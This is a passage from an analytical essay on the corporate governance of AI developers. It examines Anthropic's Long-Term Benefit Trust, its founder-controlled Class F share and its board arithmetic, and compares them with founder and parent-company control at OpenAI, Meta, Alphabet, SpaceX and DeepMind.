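In a November 2026 Associated Press story, Ortutay reported that experts think the mechanisms in Anthropic's filing give it wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test would come when the public benefit "becomes costly". She wondered whether American developers would loosen their models' safeguards under competition from Chinese ones. She also worried that people inside the "Silicon Valley bubble" sincerely believe their work is good for humanity and may not ask the right questions about how to measure it. The statute would not correct such a mistake, because sincere, well-informed directors can satisfy it even when they are wrong.

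Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor who thought Twitter's directors had to accept Musk's bid, gave the best defence of the form in the same story. He said a public benefit charter is meant to avoid that situation. Directors of a PBC could count a buyer's likely conduct as a reason to refuse, even at a very good price. The charter changes more here than in the case of the delayed model, because courts give boards less freedom in a takeover. Gadinis also expects a listed company to disclose much more about its conduct, because investors will ask questions and the company will want their trust. He thinks this disclosure could do as much as anything in Anthropic's special structure.

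In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) worry about the same freedom. They argue that OpenAI and Anthropic raise billions from investors who want a profit, then let "self-appointed individuals" decide how much of it to sacrifice, and that the resulting tension may be unmanageable. The title refers to the ice-cream maker, which kept an independent board to protect its social mission after Unilever bought it. That board later took Unilever to court. The complaint that this is unfair to investors is fairly weak in Anthropic's case, because the company described the arrangement on the cover of its prospectus and people bought the shares anyway. The prediction of conflict is more convincing, since investors who lose money to someone else's idea of the public good will look for a way to stop it.

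Stockholders in an ordinary PBC can still vote cautious directors out, so directors who want to use their legal permission to be cautious need the support of whoever elects them. Even that support has limits. Not For Private Gain, a letter about OpenAI, pointed out that directors whom a nonprofit appoints to a PBC have the same duty to balance interests as those whom investors elect, and may conclude that profit should come first. The letter goes a little too far in suggesting that the law might require that conclusion. The law would seldom require any particular answer, so the views of the directors and of the people who can remove them matter more than the corporate form.

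## A trust that elects directors: Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has up to five trustees, elects most of Anthropic's directors. The trustees together hold the company's single Class T share, which is used mainly to elect and remove directors. The share pays no dividend and carries no vote on ordinary stockholder business.

The OpenAI board that dismissed Sam Altman supervised the business directly. Anthropic's trustees instead elect directors and leave the supervision to them.

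### The design of 2023

Anthropic created the Class T stock in 2023, when it closed its Series C funding round. It wanted its directors to balance stockholders' financial interests against the public benefit when a decision's consequences would "reach far beyond Anthropic".

The Trust got its power in stages. Morley and colleagues, the lawyers who drafted the arrangement, explain that the trustees would at first elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as enough time passed or the company raised enough money. Anthropic promised that the Trust would elect a majority within four years. The lawyers described the arrangement as "a kind of modest experiment", which may explain why the Trust did not get a majority immediately.

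The Long-Term Benefit Trust is legally a purpose trust. An ordinary trust holds property for particular people, such as someone's grandchildren, who can sue trustees who misuse it. A purpose trust serves an aim instead, so its founding agreement has to name someone who can enforce it. Anthropic's agreement gives that right to the company itself and to groups of stockholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough, but not to members of the public.

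The Trust's purpose is close to the company's own. Trustees must use their powers to see that Anthropic combines the pursuit of profit with its mission and with the interests of the people it affects. The agreement does not require them to put safety first, though they may care a great deal about it.

### Who the trustees are

Anthropic chose the first five trustees. Since then, the sitting trustees have elected new ones. They must consult the company's directors and chief executive about an appointment and consider their views, but do not need their approval.

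Trustees serve one-year terms. The lawyers wanted them to review each other often, and a short term makes it easy to drop a trustee who has stopped paying attention, but also one who has become a nuisance.

Of the original five trustees, only Neil "Buddy" Shah remains. Jason Matheny, who runs the RAND research institute, left in late 2023. Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, left in 2024 for a post at the US government's AI Safety Institute. The other two, Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson, left around January 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, was joining the trust.

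Lichtenberg listed the trustees in late October, a few weeks before the listing.

| Trustee | Background | Joined |
|---|---|---|
| Neil "Buddy" Shah (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative; formerly at the charity evaluator GiveWell | 2023 |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank | 2025 |
| Ben Bernanke | Economist; chair of the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014 | Summer 2026 |
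| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist; member of JASON, which advises the US government on defence and technology | October 2026 |
| Vacant | | |

Cuéllar vacated the fifth seat in August after about seven months as a trustee. He left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026).

Cuéllar's move exposes a gap in the rule that trustees must have no financial stake, though nothing suggests that he did anything improper. A trustee who hopes for a senior job at Anthropic has a good deal to gain from staying on friendly terms with its managers, even without owning shares. Companies and governments often deal with this by making people wait a year or two before they join an organisation they have overseen. A waiting period of that length would have ruled out Cuéllar's appointment.

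Kevin Frazier, the Texas law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' role in choosing the first trustees might have helped to find people who believed in the mission, or might have produced trustees who were reluctant to oppose the founders. Three years later, the founders' direct influence should be weaker, since four of those five trustees have left. But each group of trustees picks the next, so a preference for agreeable colleagues could outlast the people who started it.

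### When the Trust first had a majority

The Trust was slow to fill its board seats, and its right to elect directors meant little while they were empty. Its appointees first made up a majority of the board on 14 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that the Trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. Popular AI reproduces the announcement.

That date comes from counting the directors. Early in 2026 the board had five: Dario and Daniela Amodei, the investors' director Yasmin Razavi, and two whom the Trust had elected, Jay Kreps and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026) reports that Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors who had also served in the first Trump administration, joined in February. Anthropic's announcement did not mention who had elected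 him, but loops worked out that it must have been the Trust, because holders of common and preferred stock had already filled all their seats.

| Period in 2026 | Directors elected by the Trust | Other directors | Trust majority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until mid-February | 2 (Kreps, Hastings) | 3 | No |
| Mid-February to 14 April | 3 (Liddell joins) | 3 | No |
| 14 April to May | 4 (Narasimhan joins) | 3 | Yes |
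| From Kreps's resignation in May | 3 | 3 | No |

Anthropic had promised a Trust-elected board majority within four years and achieved it about a year early, but the majority lasted less than seven weeks. Kreps resigned in May, presumably over a conflict of interest, and loops found his seat still empty on 7 October.

Because of the vacancy, the Trust could lose any vote that split between its directors and the others, even though it was entitled to a majority of the board. Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive could break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. If the Trust's three directors had wanted to delay a model and the other three had wanted to launch it, Dario Amodei would have broken the tie.

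The trustees had the right to fill the seat but left it empty for more than four months, including the months when Anthropic was preparing to go public and settling its future voting rules. Even loops, who is otherwise fairly neutral about the arrangement, thought they "should really get on filling that vacant seat". The trustees may have been taking their time over a good candidate, but the delay suggests that they did not expect a vote on which their majority would matter, or did not think of their directors as a bloc.

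At the listing on 19 November, the Trust was entitled to elect four of the seven directors. The founders decide the elections for the other three through their special share, so outside investors, who used to choose one director, no longer choose any.

### What the trustees can find out, and what they can do about it

Trustees who meet only occasionally need a way to stay informed about the company. An agreement with Anthropic lets them request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse some requests, for example to protect customers' confidential data or when the effort required would be clearly unreasonable relative to the benefit to the Trust. OpenAI's Foundation has a somewhat stronger position on paper, because the Foundation's own board decides which requests are reasonable.

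The trustees also get advance notice of certain important actions. loops gives two examples from the charter: transferring a sufficiently capable AI model to someone else, and transferring a majority of the company's shares. This notice is useful if the company is about to be sold, but less useful for an ordinary product launch, unless the launch falls within one of the listed actions.

After that the trustees have to work through other people. Suppose they learn that Anthropic plans to hand a powerful model to a foreign partner, and they think this is reckless. They cannot forbid it, but they can advise the executives against it, which Kahn describes as part of their ordinary role. If that fails, they can talk to the directors they elected, who can raise it at a board meeting and outvote the rest if all four agree. If those directors are not persuaded, the trustees can replace them, though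 the new directors may not be ready to act before the deal closes.

Anthropic's filing states that the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or the company's strategy, as Popular AI points out. They can only give warnings and elect or dismiss directors, which could take weeks, while a company can release a model in an afternoon. The directors they elect can block important decisions when they vote together. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), Bilanz's German version of a Wall Street Journal article, makes a common overstatement by crediting the Trust itself with this power.

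The arrangement has one clear advantage over OpenAI's. None of the four trustees sits on Anthropic's board, so they never have to vote on their own seats when replacing a director, and they can judge the board's mistakes from outside. If OpenAI's two overlapping boards made a serious mistake together, hardly anyone at the Foundation would be in a position to do the same.

### The director the Trust cannot choose alone

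According to the cover of the prospectus, the Trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" Anthropic directors. The word "generally" allows for an exception, which affects the seat that gives the Trust its majority.

A committee of the board can refuse the Trust's choice for one designated director among the four. It can also refuse to let the Trust remove that director without cause, which roughly means without misconduct or something similarly serious. If the committee refuses either, Anthropic's employees vote on the question.

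They vote with Class E stock, which Anthropic issues to employees other than the co-founders. It gives them no claim on the company's money and a vote on only a few matters. According to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), an employee who leaves for a competitor loses the stock, so a rival could not gain a say in the dispute by hiring Anthropic's staff.

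One seat in seven can decide a vote, because a board of seven needs four votes to act. Suppose the trustees believe the chief executive is hiding bad test results from the board, and they want him dismissed. The three directors elected by the founders' votes support him. The trustees can count on three others, because they can replace any who disagree. The designated director then casts the deciding vote.

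If the director with the deciding vote agrees with the trustees, the board removes the chief executive by four votes to three. If she disagrees, the trustees can try to replace her. But disagreeing about the chief executive is hardly misconduct, so the committee can object and call a staff vote. If the staff side with the chief executive, she stays on the board and he keeps his job.

The trustees control three seats freely, and the fourth only while the committee or the employees agree with them. When they appoint a designated director whom nobody opposes, they have a majority for as long as she shares their view, but they cannot be sure of regaining it after a falling-out.

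This rule recalls the staff revolt at OpenAI in November 2023. Anthropic's employees can vote instead of threatening to leave, which may well be an improvement. Trustees who know that a vote is coming have to collect and present their evidence, which OpenAI's directors never did. Employees also know more about what happens inside the company than a former central banker could, and some would probably back the Trust if they thought their own managers were being reckless.

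But the staff are far from neutral. Many own ordinary Anthropic stock as well as Class E, so a director who wants to slow the company down threatens their savings. They also work for the people the Trust may be trying to restrain. If the earlier argument about "superstakeholders" is right, the staff are an interested party, and Anthropic has asked them to arbitrate.

KSL reports that the Trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules, and that Anthropic used the resulting exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on its nominating and governance committee, which would otherwise have to be independent. If that is the committee that can object to the Trust's candidate, then the Trust's own power has allowed a founder to have a say in whether the founders get a director they don't want.

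### Can stockholders still end the Trust?

In 2023, there were three ways to make important changes to the Trust or its rights, according to Morley and colleagues. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one, until the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. Or a large enough majority of stockholders could act alone, over the trustees' objections. The required majority would rise over time, as the company gained experience with the Trust and its technology grew more powerful.

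The lawyers called the last route a failsafe, and Fried and Reiter call it a "kill switch" for investors. But when loops read Anthropic's charter in October 2026, it had no clause letting stockholders override the Trust. The closest provision allowed Class T stock to be converted into ordinary common stock, but only with the consent of the Trust and large majorities of several classes of stock.

These accounts mostly describe different documents. The charter is the company's constitution, but the Trust also has a separate agreement, which contained the failsafe too. Likewise, loops concluded that any way of dismantling the Trust must be in the Trust's own papers, which were still secret at the time. However, the lawyers had written in 2023 that the charter followed the same amendment rules as the trust agreement, so either Anthropic later changed the charter or loops and the lawyers describe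 the same clauses differently.

Anthropic published the trust agreement on 26 October as an exhibit to its registration statement. Two days later, after reading the filing closely, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. The filing also provides for a time when the Class T share no longer exists or has passed to someone not bound by the mission. KSL quotes the provision's stated aim, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

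People other than the trustees can still override the Trust, but "kill switch for investors" no longer describes that power well. On any vote that includes the founders' special share, all the other stockholders together have 49.9%, so they could not reach even a simple majority without the founders. Amazon's and Google's stock generally has no vote, so those companies could offer little help.

For the founders, the arithmetic looks quite different. If a change needs a fraction s of all the votes, and the founders' special share supplies 50.1%, they need

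(s − 50.1%)/49.9%

of the remaining votes. At a threshold of two-thirds, that is about a third of what everyone else holds. At 75% it is about half, and at 85% about 70%. (These thresholds are only examples, and the founders' ordinary shares would supply part of the total.) A founder group that still had the confidence of its staff and of the big index funds could plausibly get there. One that had just quarrelled with the trustees in public, over evidence of danger, would find it much harder.

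In 2023 the safeguard protected investors against trustees who might ruin the company. By the time of the listing, it helped the founders most, and they are among the people the trustees are supposed to oversee.

Some way of removing bad trustees is still worth having. Fried told Fortune (2026) that the independent board at Ben & Jerry's could do as it liked "no matter how much damage it would inflict on Unilever", and that nobody could easily remove it. Several US states sold Unilever holdings worth almost $1 billion from their pension funds. A trust that nobody could overrule might do similar damage at a company whose products matter far more. It is hard to find somebody suitable to hold the power to remove trustees. A court or a public official would have less at stake than the founders or investors, but Anthropic did not give the power to a court or an official.

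If the Trust disappeared, Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, but those provisions require little of them.

### Is the Trust powerless?

Sceptics were asking this long before the listing. They pointed out that Anthropic had never shown that the Trust could do anything the stockholders disliked. If a large majority of stockholders can rewrite the rules, the trustees may never dare to act against their wishes. The events of 2026 give the sceptics some support. The first majority was brief, the trustees did not hurry to restore it, and the directors they have chosen so far (two technology founders, a finance executive and the head of a drug company) would fit on the board of any large American business.

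Defenders of the Trust usually reply that its power is limited but real. The trustees can put three people on the board whom neither founders nor investors chose, and replace them at will. Opponents who wanted to stop this would have to organise a vote, win it by a wide margin, and explain to customers, regulators and their own staff why they were removing a body that Anthropic had advertised as a safeguard on its conduct. Trustees can also resign publicly and give their reasons. Either a vote to remove the Trust or a public resignation would damage a company that sells itself on being careful.

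Directors may also behave differently because they know who can dismiss them, even if nobody ever does. This kind of influence can't be observed, so it's impossible to say how much of it there has been. It would be fair to call the trustees powerless only if they were unwilling to use their powers, and no public dispute has yet shown whether they would use them.

### Is it too secretive?

For more than three years, critics were right that outsiders could not read the Trust's terms. The Wall Street Journal's article, published four days before the filing, complained that the Trust had enormous influence under secret terms. Two weeks earlier, loops had made the same complaint and had also worried about a "Voting Agreement" mentioned in the charter. The Trust seemed to be a party to this agreement, which was also secret, and as far as outsiders knew, it might oblige the trustees to elect particular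 people.

The trust agreement is now public, along with the founders' agreement and a stockholders' agreement. Rijo counted 33 exhibits in all. But Anthropic published them when it was about to sell shares. Since 2023, it had asked the public to be reassured by the trust while declining to disclose the trust's rules.

The documents also set out only the rules. According to loops, the Trust does not have to make any public filings about itself. The trustees could refuse to re-elect a colleague, be refused information they requested, or warn the company against a launch, and outsiders might never hear of it. A short yearly report from the trustees would help and would be little burden on the company.

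### Does it know enough about AI safety?

In its prospectus, Anthropic promises trustees with expertise in "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise". The four trustees cover the last three well, but it is hard to name one with expertise in AI safety. Stubbs uses AI in his research and has written about how to reproduce results when a model gives different answers to the same question. That work is relevant but fairly distant from studying how an AI system might escape its developers' control. Christiano, who had spent his career studying that problem, left the Trust in 2024. Mowshowitz concludes that the Trust still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

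One can defend choosing trustees from outside AI safety, because picking directors requires judging people's honesty and independence more than understanding neural networks. Safety researchers tend to know each other and often have friends, former colleagues or future employers at the leading developers, so an astrophysicist may find it easier to say no. Bernanke has run an institution through a financial crisis, with incomplete information and very little time, and nobody in AI safety has had quite that experience.

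This defence would be more persuasive if the trustees had elected directors with the missing knowledge. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan and Liddell. Narasimhan's background is useful, since drug companies regularly have to abandon expensive products because of trial results. But neither man has worked on the safety of AI systems, so both depend on Anthropic's own staff to tell them which test results are alarming. The trustees would have to notice if this arrangement failed, but they depend on much the same people. In October they had an empty seat of their own to fill, as well as the one Kreps had left on the board.

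## Control by founders or by a parent company

Anthropic's seven co-founders decide nearly every stockholder vote that does not belong to the Trust. They do this with a single Class F share, which the company issued just before its listing in November 2026. They hold it through their jointly owned company, the Founder LLC. The share carries 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to stockholders as a whole, but it gives no claim on profits.

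When the plan for these special votes leaked, Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* noted that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra voting power and owned relatively little of the company compared with other technology founders. Anthropic had raised $141 billion without giving them such votes. The founders took control of the general vote at the listing, when demand for the shares left buyers little room to bargain over terms.

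### How one share outvotes the public

The Class F share has no fixed number of votes. Its total adjusts so that it always makes up 50.1% of the vote. If the holders of Class A, the ordinary stock that the public can buy, have A votes between them, the founders' share has

F = (50.1/49.9) × A ≈ 1.004 × A.

When the Class A shares carry 10 billion votes, the founders' share carries about 10.04 billion. If Anthropic sells another billion Class A shares, the founders' share rises to about 11.04 billion votes, and the founders pay nothing for the increase. Dilution therefore cannot end their majority, though ordinary founders lose theirs that way after a few funding rounds.

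If the founders asked stockholders to approve a pay plan and every public share voted no, the plan would still pass by 50.1% to 49.9%. The margin would be wider once the founders voted their own Class A shares in favour. Anthropic's filing, as quoted by Lichtenberg, warns that Class A holders generally cannot affect the result "regardless of how they vote". Class A holders do keep one protection under Delaware law, which gives a class of stock its own vote on charter changes that would make its particular rights worse.

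The founders can keep this power while owning very little of the company. Lichtenberg says each holds about 240 million Class A shares, and that another block of 846.8 million shares is about 5% of the company. That implies roughly 17 billion shares, so each founder owns about 1.4% and the seven together about 10%. At the offer price of $83, each stake was worth about $20 billion. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of it, which would leave the group with about 2% of the company. A founder could give away 98% and still have a say over the Class F share. If all seven did that, they would control the general vote with about 0.2% of the stock.

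A founder can also keep the votes on shares given to charity. Among the filing's exhibits, Rijo found two irrevocable proxies that let Dario Amodei vote the Anthropic shares owned by two charities.

### When the founders disagree or leave

Any four of Anthropic's seven founders form a majority, which is enough to direct the Class F share. Popular AI lists the founders as Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. The two Amodeis would need two of the other five to form a majority.

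A founder can lose membership of the LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or giving the others "cause" for removal, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprinted Reuters story about a draft of the filing. As members leave, it takes fewer people to direct the same 50.1%.

| Founders left in the LLC | Needed to direct the share | Can they split evenly? |
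|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | No |
| 6 | 4 | Yes, 3–3 |
| 5 | 3 | No |
| 4 | 3 | Yes, 2–2 |
| 3 | 2 | No |
| 2 or fewer | The share lapses after 90 days | |

If no majority can agree, the founders' share votes in the same proportions as the Class A stock. Say a fraction a of the Class A votes is in favour. The total in favour is then

49.9% × a + 50.1% × a = a.

If the founders split three to three over a new director, the special share cancels out, and Anthropic has ordinary shareholder control for that one question. Each side would have to seek votes from index funds and pension funds, though the founders' own Class A shares and the charities' shares that Amodei votes would also count. Founders who dislike outside interference therefore have a good reason to settle their disagreements privately.

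The share lapses once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. According to Reuters, the draft counts "co-founders or their successors", so the arrangement might outlast all seven founders if those who leave can pass on their places. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to take over once enough founders have gone.

After the share lapses, the board divides into three groups of similar size that serve staggered three-year terms. On a seven-seat board, the groups might have two, two and three members, so a hostile buyer who owned every voting share could replace at most three directors at the first annual meeting and would have to wait a year for a majority. Delaware law also protects directors on such a board from removal without cause, unless the charter provides otherwise. KSL notes that large US companies have mostly abandoned staggered elections in this century because such elections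 make directors less responsive to shareholders.

As long as the Trust elects four of the seven directors, though, no buyer could win a majority. Staggered terms matter most if the Trust has also gone. The purpose of the Class F share is less obvious too, because investors could not have taken the board from the Trust even without it. The share adds control of the other three seats, a veto over stockholder proposals, and a large part of the votes needed to change the Trust, so it protects the founders from the trustees at least as much as it protects Anthropic from investors.

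### Founder votes at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

Founders elsewhere have less complicated arrangements and more power over the board.

| Company | Who controls the general vote | Share of that vote | Board seats it fills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders, by majority | 50.1%, plus their ordinary shares | 3 of 7 |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 60% | All |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, if they agree | About half | All, in practice |
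| SpaceX, owner of xAI | Elon Musk | 85.1% before the listing | All |

The figure for Zuckerberg comes from Webull, a brokerage. The founders of all three companies hold shares with ten votes each. Suppose a founder owns 13 of a company's 100 shares, which is close to Zuckerberg's position, and the other 87 shares carry one vote each. The founder then has 130 of the 217 votes, or about 60%.

Issuing ordinary shares dilutes ten-vote shares slowly. That owner would keep a majority until the company had issued 43 more ordinary shares. In October KSL carried a report that Meta was considering a record $95 billion sale of equity to pay for AI. A sale of that size would barely affect Zuckerberg's control, since Meta is worth so much more. Selling his own shares would reduce it faster. A founder with ten-vote shares needs at least one-eleventh of the company, or about 9.1%, to outvote the other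 shareholders. Anthropic's founders face no comparable minimum.

At Alphabet, neither Page nor Brin alone holds a majority of the votes, so either could block the other by siding with outside shareholders. In 2014 they had Google create a class of non-voting stock so that it could keep paying employees in shares without diluting the founders' voting power. Both gave up their executive jobs in 2019 but stayed on the board, so the two people with the most power over Google DeepMind's parent do not manage it.

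Musk can control SpaceX, and xAI with it, without anyone else's agreement. A Reuters story published by Ya Libnan contrasts this with Anthropic, where a close-knit group shares power. Musk wanted similar control of OpenAI in 2017, but his colleagues there refused.

### The 2017 fight over OpenAI

The emails made public through Musk's lawsuit record that refusal in some detail. By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's leaders agreed that they needed a commercial company but disagreed about who would control it. Musk, the largest donor, wanted to be chief executive, own most of the shares and choose most of the first directors.

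In September he proposed that he appoint four directors through his investment round, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but that this would change quickly. He hoped for a board of 12, or perhaps 16 if the board really ended up deciding the fate of the world. His four appointees would have been a third of a 12-member board and a quarter of a 16-member one. But with four of the first seven seats, he could have prevented the board from growing.

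On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever turned Musk down. They told him that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had assured them that he did not want such control, yet had insisted on it throughout the negotiation. They reminded him that OpenAI existed to prevent an AGI dictatorship, which he feared Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create. They saw no sense in building a structure that would let Musk become the dictator if he chose to. In the same message they asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and whether AGI was really his main motive.

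Musk replied that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to staying with the nonprofit. Early in 2018 he suggested attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, because he thought this was its only hope of rivalling Google. The others declined that too, and he left the board.

OpenAI published some of these emails to defend itself in litigation, so the selection is probably incomplete. Still, the founders wrote them privately, years before anyone sued. This is the clearest case among AI developers of the person with the most money asking for control. He was also a founder, which is a problem for the argument that founder control limits the power of money.

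Brockman and Sutskever's objection to Musk applies even to people one likes more, because a promise to give up control later depends on the goodwill of the person who made it. Anthropic's founders differ usefully from Musk in 2017 in that four of them have to agree and their votes fill only three board seats.

### DeepMind's bid for independence

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. The founders had some power to bargain over governance because Google wanted the company badly and they could still refuse to sell. According to press reports at the time, Google agreed to set up an ethics board and to keep DeepMind's technology out of military use.

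Google's promise of an ethics board for DeepMind may have been strong on paper. Hal Hodson reported in 2019, in the Economist's magazine *1843*, that the two companies had signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" that would put the board in control of any AGI DeepMind built. But Google never published the names of the board's members, and outsiders had no way to tell whether the board did anything.

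In 2015 Google became one of several companies under a new parent, Alphabet, and DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a separate legal status. Parmy Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal in May 2021 that one idea was a legal structure of the kind nonprofits use, because DeepMind's founders thought no single company should control an AI as powerful as the one they were trying to build. Hassabis told staff in April 2021 that the talks were over. Olson reported that a board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work.

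Google had clear reasons to refuse. DeepMind had lost £477 million before tax in 2019, and Alphabet had written off £1.1 billion that the laboratory owed it. Nearly all of DeepMind's revenue came from other parts of Alphabet. If DeepMind had become independent, Google would have kept paying for its research while giving up the right to decide what happened to the results. The founders also had less bargaining power than in 2014, when they could have sold to someone else. By 2021 Google owned the shares, the computers and the research, and the founders' main remaining threat was to leave.

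The history of DeepMind's health business suggests that internal safeguards offer little protection once the parent company wants something else. In 2016 DeepMind appointed a panel of independent reviewers to monitor its work with British hospitals, and it had promised to keep patients' data separate from Google's products. In November 2018 Google announced that it would absorb the team that made DeepMind's hospital app, and the panel came to an end. The hospitals kept legal control of their patients' records, but the panel had no power to stop Google from taking over the team or to prevent its own closure.

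It is not publicly known whether the reported 2014 promise about military use still binds anyone. In February 2025, Google dropped a public pledge not to develop AI for weapons from its AI principles, and Hassabis co-wrote the post that announced the new version.

The sale gave DeepMind money and computing power that no independent laboratory of the time could match, and years of freedom to work on problems with no obvious product, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. When Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group in 2023, Hassabis took charge of the combined group. A laboratory owned by a parent company can gain resources, scientific freedom and considerable influence, but the parent keeps final control because it can change the laboratory's managers, budget and legal form whenever the two disagree.

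Would an independent DeepMind have been safer? A large parent has more to lose, which counts for something. In the invented example used earlier, a developer with $500 billion in assets stood to gain $50 billion from a launch, and would go ahead at any risk of disaster below about 9%. If the disaster would instead wipe out a parent's $4 trillion in assets, the parent should stop at

50/(50 + 4,000) ≈ 1.2%.

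Society would still want it to stop at 0.25%, but the gap is much smaller. The comparison assumes that the damage would reach the parent, but a parent is usually not liable for a separate subsidiary's debts. Parents also have existing businesses to protect. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and seemed to threaten internet search, Google rushed out its own chatbot, Bard, within a few months. A laboratory with no search engine to protect might have felt less pressure to hurry.

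### Do founder-controlled companies do better?

Investors have mostly stopped avoiding companies whose founders hold extra votes. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, counted 31 US technology companies that went public in 2025, 15 of which had more than one class of stock. Among all IPOs that year, 41% had more than one class, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Lichtenberg reports these figures along with Ritter's results on returns since 1980, which show that technology companies that listed with unequal votes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points.

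These are good results, but they don't justify crediting the extra votes with the whole 21-point gap. Founders can insist on special shares when investors are competing for a stake, so the companies that have them were often more promising to begin with. Three years is also a short time for an arrangement that may last for decades.

Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel focus on those later decades in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017). They accept that a founder's vision may be worth protecting when a company lists, but the advantage of keeping the founder in charge tends to shrink as the business changes and the founder ages. Founders also sell shares over time, so they bear less of the cost of their own mistakes. Bebchuk and Kastiel argue that founders will nevertheless keep control long after it has stopped being good for the company.

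Founders with smaller stakes have less financial reason to step aside for a better leader. Suppose a company would be worth $10 billion more under someone else, and its founder values being in charge at $1 billion. A founder who owns 20% of the stock would gain $2 billion by leaving and should go, while one who owns 5% would gain only $500 million and would stay. At Anthropic, a founder with 1.4% would gain $140 million, or $28 million after giving away 80% of the shares. The founders' charitable pledges helpfully reduce their temptation to chase profit, but also remove most of their financial reason to leave when somebody else would do the job better.

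Sumner Redstone, who controlled about 80% of the votes at the media companies Viacom and CBS, is the usual example of the danger. When he was in his nineties, people close to him fought in court over whether he was still mentally competent, and the other shareholders had no power to intervene. Bebchuk and Kastiel propose that special votes expire after a fixed period, such as ten years, unless the shareholders who have no link to the founder vote to extend them.

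Later evidence broadly supports them. *The Life-Cycle of Dual-Class Firm Valuation*, by Martijn Cremers and colleagues, found that companies with unequal votes tend to start out at a premium to comparable companies with equal votes, but that the premium fades and eventually turns into a discount. This result and Ritter's could both be right, since they concern companies of different ages.

*Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016), by Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani, is the best academic defence of founder control. It argues that an entrepreneur may see value in a plan that outsiders cannot yet judge, and needs secure control to carry it out before they lose patience. Newspapers offer an older version of this idea. The family that controls the New York Times elects most of its directors through special shares, and Lichtenberg counts the newspaper among the models for Anthropic's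 structure. Defenders of the arrangement argue that it has protected the journalism from investors who would have cut it.

All this research measures value to shareholders, however, and none of it tests whether founders treat outsiders better.

### Protection from money, dependence on people

Founder votes keep out unwanted buyers. Nobody could buy Meta or Anthropic the way Musk bought Twitter unless the founders wanted to sell. Founder control is a simple and legally solid defence against transformative AI going to the highest bidder, and a more solid one than an ethics board at a parent company.

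Anthropic's structure does much less to counter ordinary commercial pressure. The company warns investors that the structure may lead to decisions that conflict with "short-, medium-, or long-term financial interests", according to Ya Libnan. Its example of restraint is its choice not to build image and video generators, to save computing power for research and safety. A company short of computing power might have made the same choice for purely commercial reasons. Even after keeping their pledges, the founders would each still have about $4 billion in Anthropic stock at the offer price.

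Meta is the most useful case because its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, has held a majority of the votes for as long as the company has been public. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. Ya Libnan reports that Meta had spent years resisting shareholder activists who tried to raise the issue at its annual meetings. With about 60% of the votes, Zuckerberg could defeat any proposal even if every other shareholder supported it. Founders cannot be relied on to be more cautious than other shareholders, since some of Meta's investors were asking for more care and Zuckerberg's votes allowed the company to ignore them.

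Control by seven founders should be safer than control by one, but how much safer depends on how independently they think. If each founder would get a hard question wrong one time in five, a majority of the seven would be wrong only about 3% of the time if their errors were unrelated, but 20% of the time, as often as a single founder, if they always thought alike. Anthropic's seven left OpenAI in the same period and for much the same reasons, and some have known each other for more than a decade. They have stayed united since, which helps the company's stability but is a little worrying for its judgement. The company points to its "low-ego, truth-seeking environment", and that description may well be accurate, but outsiders cannot enforce a company's culture.

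The scholars' main worry, that founders become less capable over decades, may matter less for AI than for a media company. Anthropic's leaders expect the most important decisions to come within years, while all seven founders are still there and at the height of their abilities. An expiry date ten years away would come too late to affect those decisions. During that period, the public's main protection against a mistake by the founders is the Trust's four directors and whatever pressure the company's investors, suppliers and staff choose to apply.

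## Investors and computing suppliers: influence without votes

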